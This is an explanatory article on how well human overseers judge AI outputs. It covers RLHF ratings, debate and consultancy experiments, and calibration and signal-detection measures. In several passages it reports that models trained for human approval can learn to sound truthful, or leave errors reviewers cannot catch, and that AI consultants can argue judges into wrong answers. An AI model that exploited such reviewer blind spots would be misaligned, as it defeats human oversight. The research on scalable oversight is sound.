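# How calibrated and reliable human judges of AI outputs are

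## What human overseers decide and the ways they can be wrong

Human oversight of AI means having a person decide whether to accept what an AI system produces. The person may be a paid rater comparing two chatbot answers, a doctor reading a machine's suggested diagnosis, or a programmer approving a command that a coding assistant has proposed. This person is an overseer, or judge, when their verdict determines whether the output earns a reward in training, counts as correct on a test, or takes effect in the world. Developers and regulators rely heavily on these verdicts. The share of verdicts that are right is an inadequate measure of how good an overseer is, because it doesn't distinguish between the different ways they can be wrong.

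### Where a human verdict is final

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the simplest form described in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), annotators rank several outputs of a model. The developer combines the rankings where more than one person rated the same output, and uses them to build a reward model, a second program that scores any output. Further training then makes the original model more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. Annotators compare answers instead of writing them because comparing is often much easier (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

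The standard statistical model of these comparisons gives each answer a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. If raters choose a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one 60% of the time, the wrong answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and training pushes the AI towards it. Occasional random errors do less harm, because they narrow the gap between the two scores without changing which is higher. A bias that most raters share can give the wrong answer the higher score. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

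Some ratings have no correct answer. Coyne separates annotators who stand in for the system's designers, annotators who supply evidence about some fact, and annotators who have authority to decide because they represent the public. Designers can overrule the first group, and facts can contradict the second, but no outside standard can make the third group's verdict wrong. Error rates therefore suit questions such as "is this claim true?" much better than "which reply do you prefer?". Preference ratings still need to reflect real preferences, though. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from rating data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

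Tests of AI systems depend on human verdicts too. Specialists write the answer key for an exam-style test, or read a model's long answers and mark them. Their decision becomes the reference answer, which researchers treat as true when they score anyone else. QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test that several of the experiments below use, relies on a few people for each question. It counts a question as hard if every reader with unlimited time answered it correctly and most readers with 45 seconds got it wrong. Each question had three or five readers with unlimited time.

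In professional sign-off, a system gives advice and a qualified person remains answerable for the decision. For example, under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, an organisation may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it (European Commission, *Article 14*). This rule does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under the law.

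Article 14 also sets a general duty that people overseeing systems the Act classes as high-risk must be able to understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them, while staying aware of the human tendency to over-rely on machines. This duty does not yet apply. An amending regulation the European Union signed in July 2026 sets its start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law.

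The newest kind of overseer approves the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with little direction. Agents commonly pause to ask permission, and a mistaken approval may delete a file or send a payment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that the approver is usually also the user, who must supervise the agent while trying to get a job done. They argue that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, partly because people who face a stream of permission requests stop paying close attention. Developers may also train later models on these interactions, so a careless approval can become part of the training signal.

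### Counting the errors

An overseer who can only accept or reject outputs can err by accepting a wrong one or rejecting a correct one. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, an overseer who catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones will accept 20 wrong outputs and reject 95 correct ones.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of error | The share of outputs under review that are wrong | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
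| Catch rate | The share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| False acceptance | Approving a wrong output; its rate is one minus the catch rate | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| False rejection | Refusing a correct output, also known as a false alarm | 95 of 950 (10%) |

The overseer correctly rejects 30 wrong outputs and accepts 855 correct ones, for an accuracy of 88.5%. That is lower than the 95% accuracy of someone who accepts everything without reading it. However, the overseer reduces the share of errors among accepted outputs from 5% to about 2.3%, since only 20 of the 875 accepted outputs are wrong. The overseer also rejects 95 correct outputs, which somebody has to redo or do without.

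Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The overseer stops 30 errors and causes 95 false rejections, so the review does more good than harm (leaving aside the overseer's time) if a false acceptance is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a false rejection. That is almost certainly true for a drug dose, but probably not for the wording of a routine email. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it counts both mistakes equally.

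Accuracy also changes with the material under review. If $b$ is the base rate of error, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false rejection rate, the overseer's accuracy is $bc + (1-b)(1-f)$, compared with $1-b$ for accepting everything, so the overseer does better only when $bc > (1-b)f$. With a 60% catch rate and a 10% false rejection rate, that requires more than one output in seven to be wrong. If half the outputs were wrong, this overseer would be 75% accurate, and accepting everything would be 50% accurate. With the same skill, the overseer would be 88.5% accurate if 5% of outputs were wrong. These figures assume that people catch the same share of errors however rare the errors are, which is generous. Raw accuracy is therefore a poor measure of oversight, and it is far more informative to report the catch rate and the false rejection rate separately, alongside the base rate.

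A false acceptance can have different causes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. For example, an accountant might check that the figures in an AI-written report add up. Invented figures will pass if they add up, however carefully the accountant works. A tired accountant may also miss an incorrect sum. Training or rest could help with the missed sum, but catching the invented figures would require a different check.

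### Consultancy and debate

Much of the evidence about judges comes from experiments in which a human or machine adviser tries to persuade them. One such set-up is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a deliberately harsh version of RLHF. The judge sees two possible answers to a question, and a single consultant must defend one of them while the judge asks questions. The consultant has an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) keeps the same odds by running a consultancy for both the correct and the incorrect answer to each question.

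In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers before the judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to sustain when an equally able opponent could attack it. Michael and colleagues tested it with people in every role, many of them from a university debating team. The debaters had read a short story that the judge had not, so the judge had to rely on their arguments and on the verified quotations they chose to reveal. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy.

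Neither figure estimates how often a person would be right about an ordinary chatbot's answers, because half of all consultants in these experiments defend a wrong answer and real systems are usually wrong much less often. Open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses, is closer to normal use. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term in 2024, used it for a procedure that also trains the consultant to convince the evaluator. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more loosely, without that training, and most later work does the same.

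The change matters because a judge who always agrees with the consultant is right half the time when the consultant's answer is assigned, but in open consultancy is right as often as the consultant is. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant chose correctly on 88% of questions about a text, 84% of questions without one and 71% of questions with images. The judges were weaker language models standing in for people. They scored well when the consultant had chosen the right answer and badly when it had chosen the wrong one, which in the table's terms means few false rejections and a low catch rate.

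In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) picked questions on which the model was known to be right 75% of the time and told human judges that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". A judge who always deferred to the model, like the person who accepts everything in the 1,000-output example, would have scored 75%, so a method of oversight adds something only if it beats that figure.

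### Why researchers use questions with known answers

Filling in the error table requires knowing which outputs are wrong, so researchers look for questions that the judge cannot answer alone but someone else can. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The model under study knows more than the typical participant and less than a specialist. Participants work with the model without help from the specialists, who only mark the result at the end. In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the specialists with existing answer keys, which is cheaper and has since become common.

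The design depends on the judges being non-experts, which is hard to ensure. Bowman and colleagues tested five people on each of two tasks, and on each task one person working without the model did far better than the other four (84% against 57% on exam questions, 89% against 49% on timed reading). They excluded both from the results because neither fitted the role of a non-expert. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and concluded that the remaining participants had probably done well with the model partly because they had knowledge it lacked. As models improve, people have less of this extra knowledge to contribute.

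Recording what judges believe beforehand is a partial remedy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote questions on ten little-known scientific and technological developments and asked 507 people to answer before and after reading the arguments. By design, about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate, but did not improve with consultancy. The final 57.6% is not far above a coin toss, and the benefit of debate is clear only when compared with the initial accuracy.

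None of this covers the case that worries many researchers most, in which no one knows the answer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, with fuzzy ones that lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, and most people can say whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper's main example is deciding what a collection of safety experiments implies about a new and more capable model, where a judge's approval is weak evidence that the conclusion is correct. Experiments with an answer key measure how well judges catch errors that some specialist could recognise, so they don't show how well judges would handle errors that no specialist would recognise.

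Training can widen that gap. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers optimise a system for human approval, the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. In an extreme version of the 1,000-output example, training would remove exactly the 30 errors that the overseer catches. The error rate would drop from 5% to 2%, but the overseer would catch none of the remaining 20. A catch rate measured on last year's model may therefore overstate how well people catch errors in this year's.

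### Four meanings of "reliable"

Calling a judge reliable can mean any of four things, and a judge can do well on one while failing another. Two of them are calibration, which is whether the judge's confidence is warranted, and discrimination, which is the ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. If 950 of 1,000 outputs are correct, an overseer who rates every output 95% likely to be correct is perfectly calibrated, but those ratings can't be used to filter out the errors. A judge who gives every correct output a 60% chance of being correct and every wrong one a 55% chance discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

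Agreement between judges is a separate measure. Two overseers who approve everything agree on every item and catch no errors. All of these measures can also change over a working day. If errors arrive evenly, an overseer who catches 80% of them in the morning and 40% in the afternoon has the same 60% catch rate as the overseer in the table. Anyone who tested this person only in the morning would expect 20% of errors to get through, half the actual 40%.

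## Whether judges' confidence matches their accuracy

An overseer can accept or reject an output and also state how likely that verdict is to be right. Their organisation could then act at once on verdicts given with 95% confidence and send those given with 60% to a second reviewer. This only helps if the stated confidence matches how often the overseer is right. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) takes the usual definition from earlier work in psychology, under which a judge is perfectly calibrated if events they give a probability of $p$ happen a proportion $p$ of the time. Verdicts given with 95% confidence should therefore be wrong one time in 20. If they are wrong one time in eight, the organisation acts on two and a half times as many wrong verdicts as it planned for.

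### Scoring a stated probability

Researchers can only measure calibration if judges report what they believe, and a badly chosen scoring rule gives judges a reason not to. Suppose a judge thinks a verdict is 70% likely to be right. The penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected penalty is $0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$, so the judge does best by claiming to be certain.

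Squaring the gap removes the incentive to exaggerate. The Brier score is the average squared gap, and lower is better. If a judge's real belief is $p$, the expected penalty for stating $q$ is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term is the same whatever the judge states, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only at $q = p$. The judge therefore gets the lowest expected penalty by stating their real belief, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

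The log score is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better and zero is perfect. The expected score is $p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$, and its slope in $q$, which is $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$ up to a constant factor, is zero only at $q = p$. With logarithms to base 2, a judge who says 50% scores −1 whatever the outcome.

The Brier score and the log score differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A judge who is wrong at 90% confidence gets a Brier penalty of 0.81 and a log score of −3.3. At 99% confidence, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.98, while the log score drops to −6.6. At 100% confidence, the Brier penalty is 1 and the log score is minus infinity, so a single such mistake makes the judge's average log score minus infinity too.

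A judge who says 90% on ten verdicts and is right on seven gets a Brier score of (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.25, the same as for saying 50% every time. Saying 70% every time would have scored a better 0.21. On the log score, the overconfident judge gets −1.10, which is worse than the −1 for saying 50% and the −0.88 for saying 70%. The judge was right more often than chance, but anyone who relied on the stated 90% would have done no better on either score than by assuming 50%.

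The Brier score expected from guessing depends on the number of answer options. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests how well language models' confidence matches their accuracy, uses questions with four options. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence on these questions scores 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for guessing between two options and reporting 50%. A score of 0.2 would therefore be worse than guessing on *ConfidenceBench* but better than guessing on a two-option test.

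### What a Brier score is made of

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Group the verdicts by stated probability. Let $n_k$ be the number of verdicts in group $k$, $q_k$ the stated probability and $a_k$ the share that were right. Let $N$ be the total number of verdicts and $a$ the share that were right overall. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(q_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

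Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when the judge is right much more often at some confidence levels than at others. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right verdicts. For the judge who said 90% and was right on seven of ten, reliability is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, resolution is 0 because the judge used only one confidence level, and uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The total is 0.04 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.25.

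Another judge gives 20 verdicts, with 90% confidence in ten of them and 50% confidence in the other ten. Nine of the first ten are right and five of the second ten are right, so this judge is also right 70% of the time. Reliability is 0 and resolution is 0.04, so the Brier score is 0.17. The improvement from 0.21 comes entirely from the judge having lower confidence in the verdicts that were less likely to be right.

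Judges sometimes state the probability that an output is correct instead of their confidence in their own verdict. Rejecting an output with 90% confidence is the same as giving it a 10% chance of being correct, so both produce the same Brier score. But the score breaks down differently into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, because the uncertainty term then depends on the share of outputs that are correct rather than the share of verdicts that are correct.

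In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices estimated how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Half of the images did, so uncertainty was 0.25. Over the first 100 images, reliability averaged about 0.065 and resolution about 0.055, which puts the Brier score at about 0.26. The novices classified almost 70% of the images correctly, but their Brier score would have been slightly better if they had answered 50% every time. Almost half of their answers were at most 10% or at least 90%, far more extreme than their skill justified.

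### Expected calibration error and the judge who states the base rate

Many papers report expected calibration error (ECE) instead of the reliability term. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of verdicts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{average confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\bigr|.$$

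The judge who said 90% and was right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.20.

The expected calibration error (ECE) can depend heavily on how confidence levels are grouped into bins. Suppose a judge says 55% on ten verdicts and is right on eight, then says 95% on ten more and is right on seven. With bins ten points wide, confidence and accuracy differ by 25 points in both bins, so the ECE is 0.25. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is 0.

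Narrow bins are also a problem because each one contains few verdicts. If a perfectly calibrated judge is 70% confident in each of 20 verdicts, the share they get right will differ from 70% by about eight points on average, purely by chance. ECE counts gaps in either direction as positive, so these chance gaps don't cancel, and small studies tend to overstate miscalibration.

A judge can also get an ECE of zero without looking at the outputs, as the overseer described earlier did by rating every output 95% likely to be correct when 5% were wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes a language model's ability to estimate its average error rate from its ability to identify which of its answers are wrong.

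*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example of two agents that review code. Agent A gives every submission a 70% chance of being correct, while Agent B gives 95% to correct submissions and 30% to incorrect ones. If 70% of the submissions are correct, Agent A has the better expected calibration error (ECE), at 0 compared with 0.125 for Agent B. Agent B is clearly the better choice, though, because its scores separate correct submissions from incorrect ones. The Brier score includes this separation, called resolution, and is better for Agent B, at about 0.03 compared with 0.21 for Agent A.

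The Brier score can also mislead when errors are rare. The overseer who says 95% for every output scores 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, which looks much better than the scores near 0.25 above. But this score equals the uncertainty term, so it involves no skill. A fairer measure is one minus the ratio of the Brier score to the uncertainty term, which is 0 for this overseer and 1 for a perfect one. A manager needs the base rate to decide whether to use the system at all, but it can't help an overseer decide which outputs to reject.

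### Overconfidence near certainty

Michael and colleagues gave their judges a strong reason to state honest probabilities. Each judge received a base-2 log score, minus 0.05 for each additional round of argument they requested. The screen showed judges the score they would get if each answer were correct, and a leaderboard ranked them by average score. Judges also learned the correct answer after each session.

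The same 19 people acted as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university debating team, six were members of the research team and one was a master's student. GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant in two of the four conditions.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | ECE | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| One human consultant | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
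| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| One GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, and the average judge scored lower than that in three of the four conditions. The penalty for extra rounds explains only part of this. Human consultancies lasted four rounds on average, so the penalty was at most about 0.20, and without it the judges would still have scored −1.04 or lower. If those judges had said 74% on every verdict, matching their actual accuracy, they would have scored −0.83 before the penalty. Even in human debate, where accuracy was 84%, saying 84% every time would have scored −0.63, but the judges scored about −0.75 at best.

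Judges were overconfident in all four conditions when they stated confidence above 90%. In human debate, only 88% of the verdicts they gave with at least 95% confidence were right, so they were wrong at least twice as often as their confidence implied. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in human debate and overconfident in human consultancy.

Some of those mistakes may be due to flaws in the answer key. The debaters, who had read the stories, thought that about one question in ten was ambiguous and that a few had the wrong reference answer. Michael and colleagues estimate from this that a judge could match the key only about 92.5% of the time. But they had asked judges to predict which answer the key marked as correct, so a well-calibrated judge would have allowed for the key's flaws and seldom reported more than 95% confidence.

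The differences in ECE deserve less weight. If 96 consultancies are spread evenly over five bins, each bin has about 19 verdicts, and chance alone could produce a good part of the 0.17. The researchers also added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed over that time, so the sessions are not cleanly comparable.

Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, apparently because it was so bad at defending a false answer. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so the human consultants are probably the better guide to what a judge would face today.

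*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports nearly the opposite pattern, with judges underconfident in debate. The researchers trained 30 crowdworkers and kept 21, dropping those whose answers often differed from everyone else's or whose written explanations were weak. They didn't use the correct answers to choose. The remaining judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions argued by GPT-4-Turbo, also an old model by now. The judges were right 88% of the time after debate and 78% after consultancy, and their Brier scores were also better after debate.

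In debates where judges could read only the transcript, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. By subtraction, judges were underconfident on the rest, getting roughly 77% right without giving any of them more than 70% confidence.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the GPT-4-Turbo experiment, judges chose their confidence in steps of five points and could not choose 50% or anything above 95%. Anyone who felt certain had to say 95%, which excluded most of the range where Michael and colleagues found the worst overconfidence. The crowdworkers had also spent an hour or two on a calibration training game. The results therefore don't show that debate makes people underconfident in general.

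Individual crowdworkers' accuracy and Brier scores varied more after consultancy than after debate. Nearly all of the extra variation came from sessions in which the consultant defended the wrong answer. Some people may be much easier to fool than others, but only about 11 of each judge's roughly 45 verdicts came from those sessions, and with so few verdicts, luck alone typically shifts a person's accuracy by more than ten points. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the group than about any particular judge.

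### What arguments do to confidence

Judges in both of those experiments began with no opinion, because they hadn't read the story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead chose judges who already had views. They surveyed 650 people online and selected 68, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, such as that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Each judge answered true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then went through three rounds of argument by GPT-4o and answered again. There were 448 sessions of debate and 448 of consultancy.

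The last column of the table shows what the judges would have scored by giving every verdict the same confidence, equal to their overall accuracy.

| Stage | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 |

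Before they read any arguments, the judges scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% each time. Debate improved the score by 0.041. Slightly more than half of that improvement came from judges being right more often, and the rest from confidence that fitted the verdicts better. After consultancy the score was 0.069 worse, and almost all of that came from their confidence ratings, since accuracy hardly changed.

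Judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially when their confidence was above 80%. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. Among judges with mainstream beliefs who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose about twice as much with consultancy as with debate.

The deterioration during consultancy is safer evidence than the contrast with debate, because it compares the same people on the same claims. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then invited 51 of the 68 judges to the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The chosen judges weren't better calibrated to begin with, since the Brier scores before debate and before consultancy were almost the same, but they may have been better at weighing arguments, and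 they had already had practice.

The other concern is how judges used the confidence scale. Someone who thinks their answer to a true-or-false question has a 30% chance of being right should give the other answer, yet enough judges gave ratings of 40 or below for the researchers to analyse them as a group. Those judges may have used low numbers to mean "I'm guessing". If a person says 20 in this sense and is right half the time, their Brier score is 0.09 worse than if they had said 50, even though they aren't mistaken about how much they know.

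People were also overconfident in an experiment closer to ordinary chatbot use, where no one deliberately argued for a wrong answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, recruited 301 people online. Each read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and stated the probability that each answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, participants considerably overestimated how often the models were right. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, had a much lower ECE than participants' estimates. Participants' confidence also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

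The choice of questions probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The researchers picked questions to cover the full range of the models' internal confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 55% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. People used to chatbots being right most of the time would look overconfident on this set even if they read each answer sensibly.

The wording of the answer also had a large effect on people's confidence, which was lower when an explanation opened with "I am not sure" than when it opened with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's calibration error was much smaller. A judge's calibration therefore depends partly on how the system expresses doubt. If a developer trained the next version to sound more certain, the same judge would probably become less well calibrated.

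### Whether training helps

Feedback and a proper scoring rule don't encourage judges to report their confidence honestly unless the judges understand the rule. During training, the crowdworkers in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* saw a proper score based on the squared gap between their confidence and the correct answer. Many of them concluded that they should always state the maximum confidence, which was a bad strategy under that score but would have been the best one if the penalty were unsquared. The researchers removed the score and asked for well-calibrated answers instead.

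*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites earlier research in which neither telling people the outcomes nor using proper scoring rules improved calibration. In its own experiment, novices practised with an image classifier that was right 94% of the time, then judged new images without it. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which greatly understated its accuracy. A second saw probabilities corrected to match its accuracy, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

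Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with their reliability score falling from about 0.063 to about 0.041 (lower is better). They mostly learned to give less extreme answers in general, and their ability to classify cells improved no more than anyone else's. The result is encouraging for such a simple intervention, but the participants were beginners looking at cell images, not overseers reading an AI's arguments.

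### How far the results carry

One objection is that these experiments don't resemble real oversight. Most of the judges were lay people, students or researchers, many of them specially selected, and the answers they judged were usually about as likely to be wrong as right. A radiologist reviewing a system that is right 95% of the time is in a very different position.

The objection is correct that these figures depend on how often outputs are wrong. Suppose a judge notices something that is four times as likely to appear in a wrong output as in a correct one. When half of all outputs are wrong, the chance that this one is wrong is 80%. When 5% are wrong, it's 4/(4 + 19), or about 17%. A judge who learned to say 80% in the experiment and kept saying it at work would be 63 percentage points too high on such outputs. An ECE of 0.17 or a Brier score of 0.335 from a 50/50 experiment therefore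 can't be expected to hold in a clinic or a law firm. Recchia and colleagues got somewhat closer to normal use with a model that judges knew to be right most of the time.

The objection is weaker against comparisons within an experiment. The base rate was the same for debate and consultancy, so it can't explain why confidence matched accuracy better after debate. The best evidence for this difference comes from the GPT-4-Turbo experiment, in which the researchers systematically varied which questions each judge saw under each procedure. How the judges were selected doesn't easily explain the overconfidence either. Michael and colleagues' judges were practised arguers who got feedback after every session, yet they were still overconfident when they reported confidence above 90%. Untrained people would probably do worse on the same task.

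Specialists could be better or worse calibrated than the judges who hadn't read the story and had to rely on what the debaters chose to quote. Specialists can often check an output against their own evidence, but they may also be overconfident.

Published studies that score domain experts' probability judgments about AI outputs are very hard to find. Steyvers and colleagues noted in 2024 that research on people's confidence in language models' answers was lacking even for the general public, and most of their own participants had no expertise in the subjects. So there is little direct evidence on whether doctors who are 95% sure that a chatbot's answer is correct are right 95% of the time.

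Estimating the gap between one person's confidence and their accuracy often requires 100 or more verdicts, according to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*. If 5% of outputs are wrong, 100 outputs contain only about five wrong ones, so an expert would have to review about 1,000 for researchers to see how confident they are on 50 wrong outputs.

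## Whether judges can tell right outputs from wrong ones

To catch errors, judges need discrimination, the ability to rate correct outputs higher than wrong ones. Unlike calibration, discrimination depends only on the order of the ratings.

A reviewer who rejects anything slightly odd will catch more errors than an easygoing colleague, but will also reject more correct outputs. So the share of errors a reviewer catches doesn't show, on its own, how well they can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure that ability separately from a reviewer's general readiness to accept outputs. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

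### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that a judge's impression of how wrong an output looks falls on a single scale. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but some look fine, and some correct outputs look suspicious. In the simplest version, the impressions form two bell curves with the same spread, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones. Sensitivity, or $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The judge rejects every output that looks worse than some cut-off, and the criterion, $c$, is the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves.

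Both numbers follow from the catch rate $H$ and the false rejection rate $F$. Let $z(p)$ be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it, so that $z(0.5) = 0$. The standard formulas, as in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr).$$

The overseer in the earlier example catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs. Since $z(0.6)$ is about 0.25 and $z(0.1)$ is about −1.28, sensitivity is about 1.5 and the criterion is about 0.5. A positive criterion means the overseer is reluctant to reject.

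Suppose a manager asks this overseer to be stricter. The overseer lowers the cut-off but doesn't get better at spotting errors, so $d'$ stays the same. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong.

| Criterion | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 10% | 30 | 95 | 88.5% |
| 0 | 78% | 22% | 39 | 210 | 77.9% |
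| −0.5 | 90% | 40% | 45 | 380 | 61.5% |

Moving the criterion from 0.5 to 0 catches nine more errors but rejects 115 more correct outputs, or about 13 for each extra error caught, so accuracy falls. If half the outputs were wrong, the same move would raise accuracy from 75% to 78%, so accuracy can rise or fall without any change in the judge's skill.

People do shift their criterion in this way. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI-written moral judgement about an image and a short scenario, with the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They also varied whether the verdict matched the answer key, then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error. The last two columns below are calculated from the published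 rates, averaged over the three kinds of flaw.

| Final verdict | Flaws caught | False alarms on sound reasoning | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the key | 46% | 4% | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Contradicted the key | 69% | 27% | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Readers caught far more flaws when the verdict was wrong, but this was because they reported more errors of every kind, including in sound reasoning. Their sensitivity certainly didn't improve. It appeared to drop, but that result is less certain because the 4% represents only about four people. Some of the 27% may also have been thinking sensibly, since it's reasonable to suspect an argument whose conclusion seems wrong.

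*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a more extreme shift in language models acting as overseers. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and they were always shown the review that exposed each error. When the recommendation came with a longer account of the checks behind it, the models still caught nearly every error, but the share of correct recommendations that the most affected model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Judged only by its catch rate, this model would have looked like an excellent overseer.

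### Ratings and the area under the curve

Judges who give ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts don't have a single cut-off, so researchers usually measure their discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. If a judge rates two correct answers 90 and 60 and two wrong answers 70 and 40, the correct answer has the higher rating in three of the four correct-wrong pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

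The "curve" plots the catch rate against the false rejection rate at every cut-off. If the two bell curves are equally wide, the AUC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. The overseer with a sensitivity of 1.5 has an AUC of about 0.86. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate of error or on how readily the judge rejects. It does depend on how obvious the errors are, so two AUCs are comparable only if the judges saw similar material.

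### How well people judge a chatbot's answers

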